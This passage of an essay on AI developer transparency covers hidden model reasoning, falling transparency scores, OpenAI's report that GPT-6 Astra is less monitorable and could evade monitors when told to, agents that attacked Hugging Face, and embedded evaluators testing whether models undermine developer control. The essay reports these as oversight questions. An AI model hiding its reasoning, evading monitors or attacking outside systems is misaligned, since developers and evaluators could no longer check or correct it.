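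In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it didn't want to train the model to make that reasoning presentable or let users see it unedited. Losing competitive advantage is an exposure loss in the inequality, since a rival could train its own model on the raw text.

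However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was studying the risk that agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions.

By one measure, companies now tell the public less about their AI models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, so the fall doesn't reflect companies' conduct alone. But companies also cooperated less. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports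 that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74 percent.

The transparency scores don't show that the most capable developers are the most secretive. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) places Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle of the ranking, while IBM got 95 and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Developers can also release a model's weights and still score low. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but these companies scored 32 and 26, partly because the index also covers training data and other facts that the weights don't reveal.

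Customers may matter more than capability. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell only to other businesses scored, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine on indicators about how companies build their models. Business customers can ask detailed questions and take their money elsewhere, so the gap is consistent with clients' demands encouraging disclosure, but four companies are too few to establish the cause. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes current practice mainly to individual companies' priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

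A developer can also make a model harder to read while making it more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well others can detect what the model is doing from its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning isn't in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information, which had broken the story, for causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the design.

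OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra concealed hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research.

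If OpenAI is right, Astra behaves better than its predecessor but is harder to check, so an outsider who relies on the model's reasoning has weaker evidence for the improvement. The case also counts against the hope that the most efficient designs will be the most readable. If the reported design did contribute to the decrease in readability, OpenAI gave up some readability for efficiency, even though it values readability for its own purposes. A client who wants to read the model would have even less influence over that choice.

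### The evaluators that developers have let in

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The public had recently learned how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that OpenAI also disclosed six other incidents that month, although no industry-wide standard required it to. The timing fits the idea that fear makes proof of good intent more valuable, in this case to developers who wanted the public and governments to let them carry on.

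Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. METR would see much of this information and publish its conclusions about the risks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

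OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
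- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The terms come from NDTV, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
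| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed questions, models and periods, and approved employees |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information that OpenAI holds back for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

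Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the promise Altman made in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short.

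Observers also disagree about how voluntary the programme is. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with acting when nobody was forcing it to, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure. OpenAI links the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to let outsiders assess them. To the extent that pressure caused the change, the programme is weaker evidence of what developers would do if only their customers asked.

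The agreements could be more informative than their limits on access suggest. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR can likewise publicly question Anthropic's redactions. Readers can therefore tell when a company is withholding something, which is one of the conditions for its silence to count against it.

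The condition holds only partly, because a company can always give an innocent reason for withholding information. According to NDTV, evaluators and developers have argued over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. A redaction in such a case might hide a danger, a trade secret or both.

### Why a rival would get less

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give evaluators access, but not each other's staff or agents. An evaluator doesn't compete for their customers or bargain with them, so it has less use for their secrets than a rival would. A developer may therefore give an evaluator such as METR deep access and still refuse a competitor any access.

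The rival has to rely on what the evaluator publishes, which is less useful than inspection would be. An evaluator might report that a company's models rarely disobey their developers, but even a perfectly obedient agent may cheat a rival if its developer tells it to. Before a deal, the rival would want to know the agent's instructions and whether it will keep this particular promise. An outside inspector could answer these questions, perhaps by examining the agent in a sealed environment, but it would have to do so for each important deal, which is very different from placing six people in one company for several months.

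Evaluators can also face the same difficulty as weaker agents. Apollo plans to test whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about subversion. If models do more of their reasoning outside their written text, deeper access to that text will help Apollo less. Apollo could then examine the weights and activations, but it would need methods for interpreting them that keep up with the models.

A rival also needs some reason to believe the evaluator. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess, but other interests can arise. Mowshowitz gives the example of Goodfire, whose assessment he thinks looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

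Leskelä's proposed arbitrator would avoid this problem because all the agents would build it together. Two developers could do something similar by jointly choosing an evaluator and agreeing on what it may report to each of them. Anthropic and OpenAI currently each choose their own evaluators.
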